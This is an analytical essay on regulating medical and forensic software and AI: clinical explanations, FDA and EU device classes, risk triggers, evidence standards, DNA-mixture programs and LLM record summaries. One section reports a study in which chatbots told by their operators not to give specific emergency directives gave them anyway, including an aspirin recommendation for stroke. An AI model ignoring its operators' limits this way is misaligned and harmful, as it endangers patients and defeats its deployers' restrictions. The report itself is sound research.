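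Other studies have found little effect from explanations. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports that AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and that adding explanations raised it only to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant gain. In an earlier experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, AI advice with simple explanations changed prescriptions no more than the advice alone. How useful the doctors found the explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced them. A maker therefore can't use doctors' opinions of the explanations to show that its software is reviewable.

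Some of the evidence is more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites one that varied whether the advice was correct. In that study, clinicians with explanations were better at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The type of explanation matters too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study where radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the particular X-ray than with ones that compared it with typical examples.

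The user's expertise also seems to matter. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises dermatology experiments in which explanations, some written by language models, led lay people to defer more to the AI, while experienced physicians better resisted wrong advice. This supports Congress's decision to limit the exclusion to software for professionals. But Dratsch's radiologists were also professionals, and experience reduced their errors without eliminating them.

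An explanation can also misdescribe the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that most explanation methods make a system look more interpretable than it is. A doctor who carefully checks such an explanation may find it plausible but learn little about why the program produced its output.

The fourth criterion therefore identifies software whose errors a careful doctor *could* catch, whether or not doctors actually do. The FDA says some makers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion. If that testing included recommendations the maker knew were wrong, it would measure what matters, which is whether doctors catch the errors.

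### Chatbots in an emergency

General-purpose chatbots aren't subject to these criteria because their makers don't present them as medical products. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether two of them, GPT-4 and Llama-3, would still give the kind of advice that makes software a medical device. Both were 2024 versions that are now long out of date.

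The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, and that it must not give specific directives, especially in emergencies. They asked about preventive care and five emergencies, including a cardiac arrest and an opioid overdose, and repeated each scenario five times. On preventive care, both models ended up following the rules. In the emergencies, all 25 of GPT-4's responses and 13 of Llama-3's 25 contained device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's own guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates.

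Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but their examples include Llama-3 recommending aspirin for an acute stroke, which could do serious harm if the stroke came from bleeding in the brain. A neurologist would notice the danger, but a relative at home probably would not, and would have no time to look it up.

Instructing a chatbot can't keep it outside the device criteria, at least if later models behave like earlier ones. But device status in American law depends on the maker's intention, so a disclaimer can keep the same chatbot outside device regulation even when people use it for medical advice. Martin and Peile, writing for a Harvard health law centre, argue that ChatGPT Health is a medical device, though unregulated, because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market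 used generative AI in a regulated way. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's August discussion paper on such devices leaves open which functions count as devices.

### Can accuracy replace explanation?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued in the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal, that medicine should not insist on explainable AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

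1. Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods.
2. Medical explanations have a poor record. Doctors have given many useless or harmful treatments because a plausible theory supported them.
3. What justifies a treatment is therefore careful evidence that it works for a particular purpose.
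4. The same standard should apply to AI. A regulator that prefers a less accurate system because people can understand it may harm patients.

To illustrate the possible harm, suppose an opaque program misses 50 of every 1,000 cancers and an explainable one misses 100. The explainable program is the better choice only if its explanations help doctors catch at least 50 more of its misses than of the opaque program's. The experiments give little reason to expect that. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from them and recommends verifying what systems do instead of asking them for explanations.

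The main objection is that a program's accuracy may not carry over to different patients, and a doctor who doesn't know what the program relies on can't predict when it will. Accuracy can even depend on who operates the equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with the same ultrasound AI, and its accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent across operators. The percentages are rough, since with five patients they represent a range from two correct answers to five.

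Rich Caruana and colleagues described a more troubling case in 2015. A model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records, because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it might have sent home patients who needed that care to survive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed its accuracy, but a doctor who saw the asthma rule would have rejected it at once.

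London's position can accommodate this case, because he wants validation for the specific use. The records showed that the model could predict deaths under existing care, not that it could safely decide who needs care. A trial of the decisions themselves would have exposed the fault, but such trials are rare. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports that of 1,357 AI devices cleared by the FDA, researchers found only three tested for their effect on patients' health. Aspirin has had far better evidence behind it, so the comparison with drugs does not yet justify relying on most of these devices.

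The usual response to changing patients is to keep testing devices after sale. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes periodic revalidation or performance monitoring for devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a similar approach. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the agency's idea of a "competency assessment" modelled on physician training, which would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical settings. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards.

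All this remains tentative, since FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper that changes no policy. It drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

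Monitoring also requires many cases whose true answers eventually become known. Suppose a program's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent when a clinic's patients change. If the clinic checks 100 cases, it should expect four errors instead of two, but it would see four or more about one time in seven even if the rate had stayed at 2 percent. If it checks 1,000, it should expect 40 errors instead of 20, and an unchanged rate would hardly ever produce that many. A small clinic might take years to collect 1,000 cases, and it may not learn of a missed cancer until long after the scan.

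A regulator also can't count on doctors to notice the decline themselves. In experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians chose whether to give patients a treatment and then saw the outcomes, but they struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI's suggestions. Somebody therefore has to collect and count the errors, but American law doesn't require the FDA to do this for software excluded from device regulation.

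## How much harm a wrong output can do

No law requires anyone to count a step counter's errors, and hardly anyone would want such a law. A walker whose phone shows 9,800 steps instead of 10,000 loses nothing, while a faulty heart-risk score can leave people without a drug that would have kept them alive. Under a test based on stakes, the heart score would therefore get heightened scrutiny, regardless of how either program works.

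The stakes of a wrong output depend on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many people it affects. An error can rank high on one of these and low on another. Wrong radiotherapy doses are rarer than wrong parking fines, for example, but a fine is easy to refund and a dose cannot be undone.

A regulator can use the harm a wrong output could do to decide whether a tool gets extra scrutiny at all (a trigger) or how strict that scrutiny should be (a scale). American device law mostly uses potential harm as a scale, through its risk classes. The AI Act mostly uses it as a trigger, because every system in its high-risk class faces much the same duties. Classification mistakes matter less on a scale, because a tool placed one step too low still gets some review, while a tool that a trigger misses gets none.

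### The international grid for medical software

The best-known scale for medical software comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers programs that serve a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, and sorts them into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Only informs |
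|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Category IV | Category III | Category II |
| Serious | Category III | Category II | Category I |
| Non-serious | Category II | Category I | Category I |

A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or a similar decline. It is serious if treatment is not normally urgent but errors could lead to harm such as an unnecessary biopsy or lasting damage. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and need only minor treatment. Children can count as a fragile group, which points towards the critical category. Software for a serious condition also moves up to that category if lay people use it without specialist support.

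The columns describe how the output is used. Software counts as treating or diagnosing if somebody will act on its output immediately or soon. It counts as driving clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, and as merely informing if it gathers facts or lists options without prompting immediate action.

In the forum's examples, a program that reads brain scans to tell whether a stroke comes from a clot or from bleeding is in category IV, because the drug that dissolves a clot can kill a patient who is bleeding. A program that stores old blood pressure readings for a doctor's later review is in category I. A calculator that works out a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal is in category II, as an aid to treating a serious condition. That last placement is doubtful, because using the calculator at home without professional support seems to belong in the critical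 row under the forum's own rule about lay users, which would make it category III. Category III also seems more fitting because too much insulin can kill.

Only the rows of this grid measure stakes. The columns measure how far the output determines what happens next, which is close to the test of material influence. Combining the two can put programs with very different potential for harm in the same category. Category III contains both a program that plays sounds to relieve ringing in the ears and one that plans radiation treatment for tumours. The first "treats" a condition that the forum rates as serious, while the second only aids treatment of a critical one, but an error in the second could do far more damage.

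IMDRF says that a program's transparency doesn't affect its category, though it can affect safety. The number of patients also has little effect on the category unless public health is at risk. The grid was never meant to be a legal classification. The FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces it, but US law still determines American device classes.

### What the regulators changed in 2025

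IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the grid. It also covers software inside hardware devices, such as the program that controls an insulin pump. IMDRF now asks makers to describe many more features, including two that resemble other candidate triggers. One is autonomy, which ranges from advice that a clinician considers to an output that takes effect with nobody involved. Software that clears normal scans by itself and sends abnormal ones to a doctor falls in between. The other is explainability, which ranges from a decision tree that the user can follow to a system too complex for users to understand.

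The document offers no new grid and expresses doubt that every program has one correct category. That doubt is probably justified, but a list of considerations gives little help to a small company that needs to know whether to pay for an outside assessor.

Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. IMDRF notes that there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, and suggests setting it to 1 and estimating the rest of the risk from other factors if possible.

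Suppose program A fails once in 1,000 uses, and half of its failures injure somebody. Program B fails once in 10 uses, but doctors catch nearly all its failures and only one in 100 causes an injury. A therefore causes one injury per 2,000 uses and B one per 1,000, so B is twice as dangerous if the injuries are equally severe. A regulator who assumes that both programs fail every time would judge A to be 50 times as dangerous as B.

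That assumption makes sense for a trigger, because the only failure rate available before anyone has tested the programs may be the maker's optimistic estimate. It makes much less sense for deciding whether a finished product is safe enough to sell, since A's low failure rate is its main strength.

### Europe's Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of class I software can generally declare compliance themselves, while the higher classes need an outside assessor called a notified body. Under Rule 11, as the Johner Institute quotes it, software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions starts in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious decline in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or an irreversible decline in health. This wording leaves virtually no medical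 software in class I, according to *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, a review by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. "May cause" also sets no minimum likelihood, so a cautious assessor can justify a high class by imagining a long enough chain of events.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a version that starts software in class I and uses the terms of the international grid (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation*, 2025).

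| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | I or IIa | I or IIa |

The bottom row is uncertain because the draft puts software in class IIa if its output is for a condition "in a non-serious situation", and it is unclear whether this covers every role. Gleiss Lutz warns that the broad wording could leave hardly any software in class I. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* also concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or higher, but A&O Shearman thinks significantly more of it could move to class I.

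The draft's structure favours the narrower reading. The draft assigns a lower class to software that only drives management in a critical situation, which would make little sense if the words "in a critical situation" already covered every role. By the same reasoning, "in a non-serious situation" should cover only software that treats or diagnoses. But makers shouldn't have to infer this, because lawmakers could make it explicit by adding three words.

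The answer matters for the AI Act too, because medical AI that needs an outside assessor is high-risk under the Act. For example, a program that predicts healthy people's risk of migraine falls in category I of the international grid. If the narrower reading is right, its maker would need no notified body and would avoid the Act's high-risk duties. Otherwise, it would need a notified body and have to meet those duties. The Commission had proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act. Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this in May 2026, but let the Commission limit the Act's application where device law gives equivalent protection.

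The current Rule 11 remains in force. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal but made some changes. The UK Government said in a memorandum that it expects the EU to adopt the reform in the second quarter of 2027.

### A list, a definition and a score

Outside medicine, lawmakers have accounted for the severity of possible harm in public rules in at least three ways. The AI Act uses a closed list, which names particular high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes pricing life or health insurance for individuals, but not pricing car insurance.

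With a list, makers don't have to estimate harm, because legislators have already done so for whole categories of use. A company can usually find out whether its product is covered before writing any code, although the exemptions for tools with little to decide can be disputed. However, legislators have to anticipate each dangerous use. The Commission can add uses that pose at least as much risk as those already listed, considering among other things how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect and how easily it could be corrected. But it can add them only within the eight listed areas, so covering a dangerous use outside those areas would require new legislation.

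In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies a general definition of "high-impact" AI. A system qualifies if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, health and safety, and access to housing, credit or public services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, and give affected people a way to appeal, among other safeguards.

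This definition can cover a use that nobody foresaw, but it depends on both the stakes of a decision and the output's influence on it. Suppose a veterans' hospital uses a program to estimate patients' risk of suicide, and a psychiatrist reads the score alongside her own notes. A wrong score could contribute to a patient's death, yet the hospital might argue that the notes were the principal basis for her decision. The memorandum reduces this problem by listing uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including patient risk assessment. But each agency judges its own software and can still conclude that a listed use doesn't meet the definition.

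Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, grades automated systems by what is at stake in their decisions. A federal department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score puts the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely impact | Duration | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system may |
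| II | Moderate | Probably reversible and short-term | The system may |
| III | High | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must |

Canada's levels account for reversibility, which the American definition doesn't mention. Canada's approach seems right, since a benefit stopped for a week is a different harm from a deportation, even if both are "significant".

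The scoring has a weakness, though. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the available points for its safeguards gets 15 percent off its impact score. Level III begins just above half of the maximum score, so the discount would move a system at 55 percent down to level II, where a person would no longer have to make the final decision. Good consultation and documentation don't make a wrong refusal any easier to reverse. The medical regulators avoid this problem by advising makers to categorise software before counting any safeguards.

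### A contract dispute and a murder trial

Federal evidence law doesn't adjust for stakes. Rule 702 sets the same more-likely-than-not standard whether the case is about a late delivery or a murder. In Bourjaily v. United States (1987), the Supreme Court confirmed that judges use this standard for preliminary questions about evidence in criminal trials as well as civil ones.

The obvious argument for a stricter standard in a murder trial is that a mistake there could put an innocent person in prison for life. Some simple algebra shows what this argument needs. Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the probability that a method is reliable, *a* the harm done by admitting an unreliable method, and *b* the harm done by excluding a reliable one. Admitting the evidence is better when *pb* exceeds (1 − *p*)*a*, which means when

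*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, as under Rule 702. Making the bricks ten times more valuable multiplies both *a* and *b* by ten, which does not change the threshold. Higher stakes justify a higher threshold only if they make one mistake worse relative to the other.

In a murder trial, admitting unreliable prosecution evidence is probably worse than excluding reliable prosecution evidence. If it is nine times as bad, the court should admit the evidence only when the method behind it is at least 90 percent likely to be reliable. But when the defendant offers the evidence, such as an AI analysis suggesting that someone else is in the video, excluding a reliable method might convict an innocent person. If that mistake is nine times as bad as admitting an unreliable method, the threshold should be 10 percent. Applying a stricter standard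 to both sides in murder trials would therefore hurt some innocent defendants.

Opponents of varying the admission standard with the stakes reply that the law already accounts for them at the end of the trial, when jurors may convict only if they have no reasonable doubt. They argue that raising the standard for admission as well would count the same concern twice. A judge could also then find a breath-testing program reliable enough for a dispute over a driving licence but not for a trial over a fatal crash, though its error rate is the same in both.

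The reply about reasonable doubt assumes that jurors can see how weak the evidence is, but judges screen expert evidence largely because jurors often can't. Courts also haven't applied the same standard equally in civil and criminal cases. The law professor Michael Risinger found in 2000 that civil defendants usually won their challenges to the reliability of plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to the prosecution's. Given the stakes, one would expect the opposite. Part of the reason may be that companies can afford better challenges than most people accused of crimes.

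It may be better to keep the same standard of reliability whatever the stakes, and vary the effort spent on checking that a program meets it. Spending $50,000 to validate a program is absurd in a dispute over $20,000 worth of bricks, but it is little to spend before a life sentence. A judge in a murder trial could require earlier notice, fuller disclosure and tests on material like the evidence in the case, and still ask only whether the method is probably reliable.

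### A bathroom scale and a child's medicine

A father needs his daughter's weight to calculate her dose of medicine. She won't stand still, so he weighs himself, weighs himself again while holding her, and subtracts. His bathroom scale can be wrong by a kilogram either way. He weighs 80 kilograms and she weighs 10, but the scale shows 79 for him alone and 91 for the two of them, so he concludes that she weighs 12. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, he gives her 180 milligrams instead of 150, which is 20 percent too much. With many medicines this would do no harm, but with some it could put her in hospital.

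The scale exercises no judgment, so most of the other tests would exclude it. A test of stakes rightly includes it, because the harm to the girl is no less serious when it comes from an instrument reading. But duties designed for AI would be useless here. The scale has no training data to check for bias, and an explanation of how it works wouldn't reveal the error. It needs to be tested with known weights.

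European law handles this quite well. Under a 2014 directive on weighing instruments, a scale for weighing patients in medical practice must pass an accuracy assessment, but a scale for home use need not. Medical device law treats simple products with a measuring function, such as a plastic cup with millilitre marks, in a similar way. Under the European Commission's proposal, the outside assessor would look only at the aspects of quality management that concern measuring. In both cases, the rules require a check because of the stakes and set its scope according to the kind of tool.

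The father's scale would still be exempt from oversight, because its maker sold it for weighing adults at home. To cover it, a regulator would have to test every bathroom scale as strictly as a hospital scale, which would raise the price of millions of harmless scales to protect the few children whose parents use them to work out a dose. A warning on the medicine bottle would probably do more good.

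### A $20 mistake, a million times

A water company sends quarterly bills to 250,000 customers, and a program decides whether to add a $20 late fee to each one. That makes a million decisions a year. If 1 percent of them wrongly add the fee, the expected harm from each decision is 20 cents, too little for any regulator to act on. But over the year the program wrongly charges 10,000 fees, worth $200,000.

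A small lender's program might make 100 mortgage decisions a year, also with a 1 percent error rate, and each mistake might cost somebody $50,000. The expected harm would be one mistake a year, or $50,000, which is a quarter of the water company's total. The lender's program is on the AI Act's list because it evaluates people's creditworthiness, while the late-fee program probably isn't.

Adding up dollars somewhat overstates the harm of many small errors. Most people would rather see 2,500 households lose $20 each than one household lose $50,000, because the larger loss could cost someone their home. But if the program misreads payments from one bank, the same 2,500 customers might pay the fee every quarter and lose $80 a year. A group of clerks would probably make different mistakes with different customers, whereas the program repeats one mistake wherever the same conditions arise. Few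 people will spend an afternoon on the phone over $20, so the company may never hear about the error. Robodebt's debts averaged about A$4,000, which was large enough for people to fight, and the scheme still ran for years.

The late-fee program needs a different kind of scrutiny from the lender's. If a clerk checked every fee decision at a cost of $1 each, the company would spend $1 million to prevent at most $200,000 of harm. A single $30,000 test that found a fault behind half the errors would prevent $100,000 of harm in the first year. Human review of each decision suits the lender better. Its 100 reviews would cost $200 each, or $20,000 in total, and would be worthwhile if they caught more than 40 percent of the errors.

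A regulator could catch the late-fee program by making the number of people affected part of the trigger. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms, putting extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, even though most individual posts do little harm. But a maker often can't know before sale how many people its program will affect, since it might sell the same billing program to three water companies or to 300. The trigger would then have to apply after launch, when many customers would already have paid the wrong fees.

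## Five hard cases put through every test

A test of discretion would exclude the water company's late-fee program from oversight, but a test based on the number of people affected would include it. The tests are more evenly split on other tools, so a regulator's decision would depend on which test it used.

Roth's version of the test for whether a machine makes a claim is the useful one here, because the courts' hearsay version can't distinguish one tool from another.

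### A copied phone and a list of key contacts

Police who seize a phone usually copy it with extraction software, such as Cellebrite's. The software reads the phone's storage, rebuilds the messages, photos and call records, and exports them to a searchable file. Detectives can then run an AI tool on that file and ask it who the owner's key contacts are.

Two guests at the May 2026 meeting of the committee on evidence rules, Nicole Owens and Andrea Roth, drew the same distinction between these steps, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report. Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, thought that a copy that simply mirrors the phone might not need an expert, but that an AI tool's inferences about patterns or relationships should meet the requirements of Rule 702.

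Suppose the phone holds 12,000 messages. The owner exchanged 3,000 of them with his mother, 1,100 with a colleague, and 14 with an unsaved number, and those 14 were all sent in the two hours before a robbery. These counts are instrument readings. Ranking the contacts by volume will put the mother first, ranking them by timing will put the unsaved number first, and ranking them by how well they connect separate groups of friends may put the colleague first. No agreed rule determines which contact is "key", so the ranking is a judgment-bearing output.

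Most of the tests separate extraction from ranking in the same way. The extraction software only copies claims made by the people who wrote the messages. Reading the messages aloud would take no expertise, copying them involves few decisions, and an examiner can check a copy against the phone. The ranking is a new claim, and an analyst who drew the same conclusion from 12,000 messages would probably have to qualify as an expert.

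The tests of influence and stakes don't distinguish between the steps. A copied message that reads "I did it" can decide a murder trial, and a list of contacts in the same trial carries the same stakes. Both tests depend on how the output is used, so under either one the copy would be as likely to need a reliability hearing as the ranking.

Such a hearing would make some sense. Extraction software has to decode each app's files and convert stored times to local time, and a wrong time-zone setting can move a message from late evening to the next morning. Mealey's *N.J. Appeals Court* (2025) summarises a case in which a driver convicted over a fatal crash challenged a detective's testimony about texts retrieved from his phone. The court upheld the testimony under *State v. Olenowski*, which sets New Jersey's reliability standard for expert evidence in criminal cases.

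Furman's committee preferred to keep extractions out of Rule 707, which is one reason its redraft refers to "artificial intelligence". The Department of Justice objected that many common technologies combine AI with other software. That objection applies here because one product may print the messages and the list of key contacts in a single report. A judge would have to decide which pages of the report the rule covers instead of classifying the product as a whole.

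The ranking only partly passes the reviewability test. If the tool displays the 14 messages behind its choice, a detective can read them in about a minute. But to check whether the tool overlooked someone more important, she would have to read the rest, which would take nearly 17 hours at five seconds a message.

### How strongly does a DNA mixture point to a suspect?

Forensic laboratories compare people's DNA at a set of places where it varies. Everyone has two versions at each place, one from each parent. A clean sample from one person therefore shows at most two versions per place, and an analyst can compare it directly with a suspect's. A mixture shows several people's versions on top of each other. If there is very little DNA, one of a contributor's versions may fail to appear (drop-out), or contamination may add a version that belongs to nobody involved (drop-in).

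Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix model these effects and report a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the measurements if the suspect contributed / probability of the measurements if an unrelated person contributed instead

Suppose a sample from a victim's hand contains the victim's DNA and one other person's. At one place it shows versions 12, 14 and 16. The victim has 12 and 14, and the suspect has 14 and 16. Ignoring drop-out and drop-in, the suspect's presence would produce exactly these versions, so the top of the fraction is 1. A stranger would have to supply the 16 and have nothing outside the three. If each version makes up 10 percent of those in the population, the probability of such a stranger is

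0.1² + 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05

The ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. Five independent places like this one would give 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

*When algorithms testify* correctly reads this figure as a comparison of how probable the DNA *profile* is under each explanation. It isn't the odds that the suspect contributed. If roughly a million other people could equally well have left the DNA, the odds that the suspect did were about one to a million before the test, and the test raises them to 3.2 to 1, a probability of about 76 percent. But the Kings County Supreme Court in New York described testimony that a mixture was "X times more (or less) likely" to contain a particular person's DNA, which is a statement about whether that person contributed. This is another example of Roth's inarticulate machine, because a sound calculation can reach the jury as a claim it doesn't support.

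This software needs scrutiny under almost every test. It produces a claim that only an expert could make, nobody can check the figure by hand, and the result can help imprison someone for life. The only debatable point is whether the exemption for tools that aren't AI applies, because people wrote the statistical model but the program infers the contributors' profiles from the data. That exemption rarely matters in practice, since an analyst usually presents the result and the rules on expert evidence already apply.

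In *State v. Pickett*, the prosecutors asked for a reliability hearing. Two men had fired into a crowd in Jersey City in 2017, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The DNA on a revolver was too poor for ordinary analysis, but TrueAllele linked it to Corey Pickett. His lawyers asked for the source code. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, offered to let their expert look at the code under supervision and take handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. Its co-founder, Mark Perlin, added that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

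The trial judge refused the request, but the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) reversed that decision. A defendant who shows a particular need for the code can have it under a protective order, along with records of the program's design, testing, bugs and changes. The trial judge has to consider:

- whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert;
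- how specific it is;
- how the court can protect the company's secrets;
- any other relevant facts of the case.

Perlin's estimate is a weak objection, because a reviewer can focus on the parts that handle drop-out and run the program on test data. Pickett's expert complained that the company's terms would have prevented him from running it. The court also pointed to New York City's DNA program, which laboratories had used in thousands of prosecutions before a code review exposed its faults. According to one brief in the case, the city program's code did not carry out the methods that its validation studies described. The court cited coding errors in STRmix too, although STRmix (2021) disputed some of the briefs' claims about the program.

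Validation studies may not cover the version of a program used in a case. According to the briefs, the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's sample was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. Code review also has limits, because it can show that a program does what its designers intended, but the designers' assumptions may still be wrong.

### Two programs, one sample

Suppose that at a sixth place the suspect has a version that the sample doesn't show. He may still have contributed if that version dropped out. If the measurements there have a 5 percent probability when a stranger contributed, a program that gives them a 10 percent probability when the suspect contributed will double the ratio, and one that gives them 1 percent will divide it by five. With three such places, the overall ratio is 25.6 million using 10 percent and 25,600 using 1 percent. Real programs would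 adjust the stranger's 5 percent too, but a program without bugs could produce either figure.

A New York murder case depended partly on choices of this kind. Someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam in 2011, and prosecutors charged Oral Nicholas Hillary, a former partner of Garrett's mother. About 95 percent of the DNA in scrapings from the boy's fingernails was his own and 5 percent was someone else's, according to slides by Cybergenetics (2016). The state police laboratory could neither include nor exclude Hillary, and TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. The prosecutors then turned to John Buckleton, one of the developers of STRmix. Later slides by Cybergenetics (2019) put the match statistic from "other software" at ten million, but the company competes with STRmix, and the judge's decision gives no figure.

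In *People of the State of New York v. Oral Nicholas Hillary*, Judge Catena (2016) accepted that STRmix was generally reliable but excluded its result. The state police laboratory had never validated the program on its own samples, so Buckleton had to take data from other sources and choose settings he believed the program would tolerate. He set the drop-in rate to zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele solves 1963 Winnebago cold case using “inconclusive” DNA* quotes the company's own submission that STRmix would have excluded Hillary if Buckleton had counted fainter signals. Hillary was acquitted in September 2016.

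A test of discretion applied only to the software would have missed the main problem, because the expert made the doubtful choices before the program ran. Catena could consider those choices because he examined how the laboratory and the expert had used the program in this case, as well as whether scientists generally accept it.

The programs can also differ widely when they support the same conclusion. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal case in which both favoured the view that the defendant had *not* contributed to a sample. STRmix put the ratio at 24, and TrueAllele put it between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson concluded that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions". Cybergenetics replies in *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case* that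 the programs received different amounts of data because STRmix ignores signals below a threshold. That may well explain the gap, but it doesn't settle which figure a jury should use.

Large conflicts seem uncommon. *A tale of two PG systems* (2024) compared the programs on 48 mock samples and found that their results agreed about 91 percent of the time on whether the evidence supported a person's presence, counted against it or was inconclusive. Courts still admit the software. In March 2025, trial judge Lemieux refused to exclude results from two versions of STRmix after a hearing in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro*.

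### A summary of a patient's record

A hospital patient's notes can run to hundreds of pages, and language models now condense them for doctors who have no time to read them. The FDA's guidance on decision support software, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists patient summaries among the functions that can stay outside device law. That is easy to accept for a program that prints the latest test results under fixed headings, but harder for a language model, which also selects what to leave out.

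Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, looked for omissions in 25 hospital summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their program picked out sentences from the notes that seemed to be missing from each summary, and two doctors judged the ten strongest candidates for each. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.64 important omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.84. Both doctors agreed on at least one important omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. The true number of omissions could be higher, since the doctors saw only ten candidates per summary, or lower, since the researchers included no decoys to test how readily the doctors would approve any suggestion.

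Two doctors with the same notes agreed on only about half of the omissions that either of them confirmed (2.84 versus 5.64). This matters for the classification because if no agreed rule determines what belongs in a summary, the summary is a judgment-bearing output even when every sentence in it is true.

Reported omission rates vary enormously, from 3 or 4 percent in controlled settings to 47 percent in evaluations of whole patient visits, according to *CARE* (2026). Part of the reason is what researchers count. The 47 percent comes from Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, and is the share of GPT-4's summaries that left out something relevant. One of the low figures, 3.45 percent, is a rate per sentence. If a summary needs 18 facts and the model independently drops each with a probability of 3.45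 percent, the chance that it drops at least one is

1 − 0.9655¹⁸ ≈ 0.47

The two studies used different models and records, so the match is a coincidence. But a maker could truthfully advertise the low figure for a product that fails nearly half its users in some way.

AI summaries seem to omit information more often than they invent it. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected ten doctors' comments on 147 summaries and counted 46 complaints of missing information and five of errors or inventions. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few notes at a time, so newer models should do better. One doctor complained that a summary had called a patient's heart-valve disease moderate when the notes said severe. People make mistakes in summaries too, and the article's own discussion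 reverses the two descriptions.

AI summaries come closer to doctors' summaries than the omission counts suggest. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, blinded clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital and found the AI versions less complete but about as correct and more concise. Both reviewers trusted 85.3 percent of the AI summaries and 95.5 percent of the doctors'. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated records and found that the AI version scored higher in 25 of 70 cases.

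The reviewability test gives a mixed result. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries that link key details to the original notes, so a doctor can check in seconds that a nurse recorded an allergy. But if the model left the allergy out, the doctor would have to read the record to find the omission, which is the work the summary is meant to spare her.

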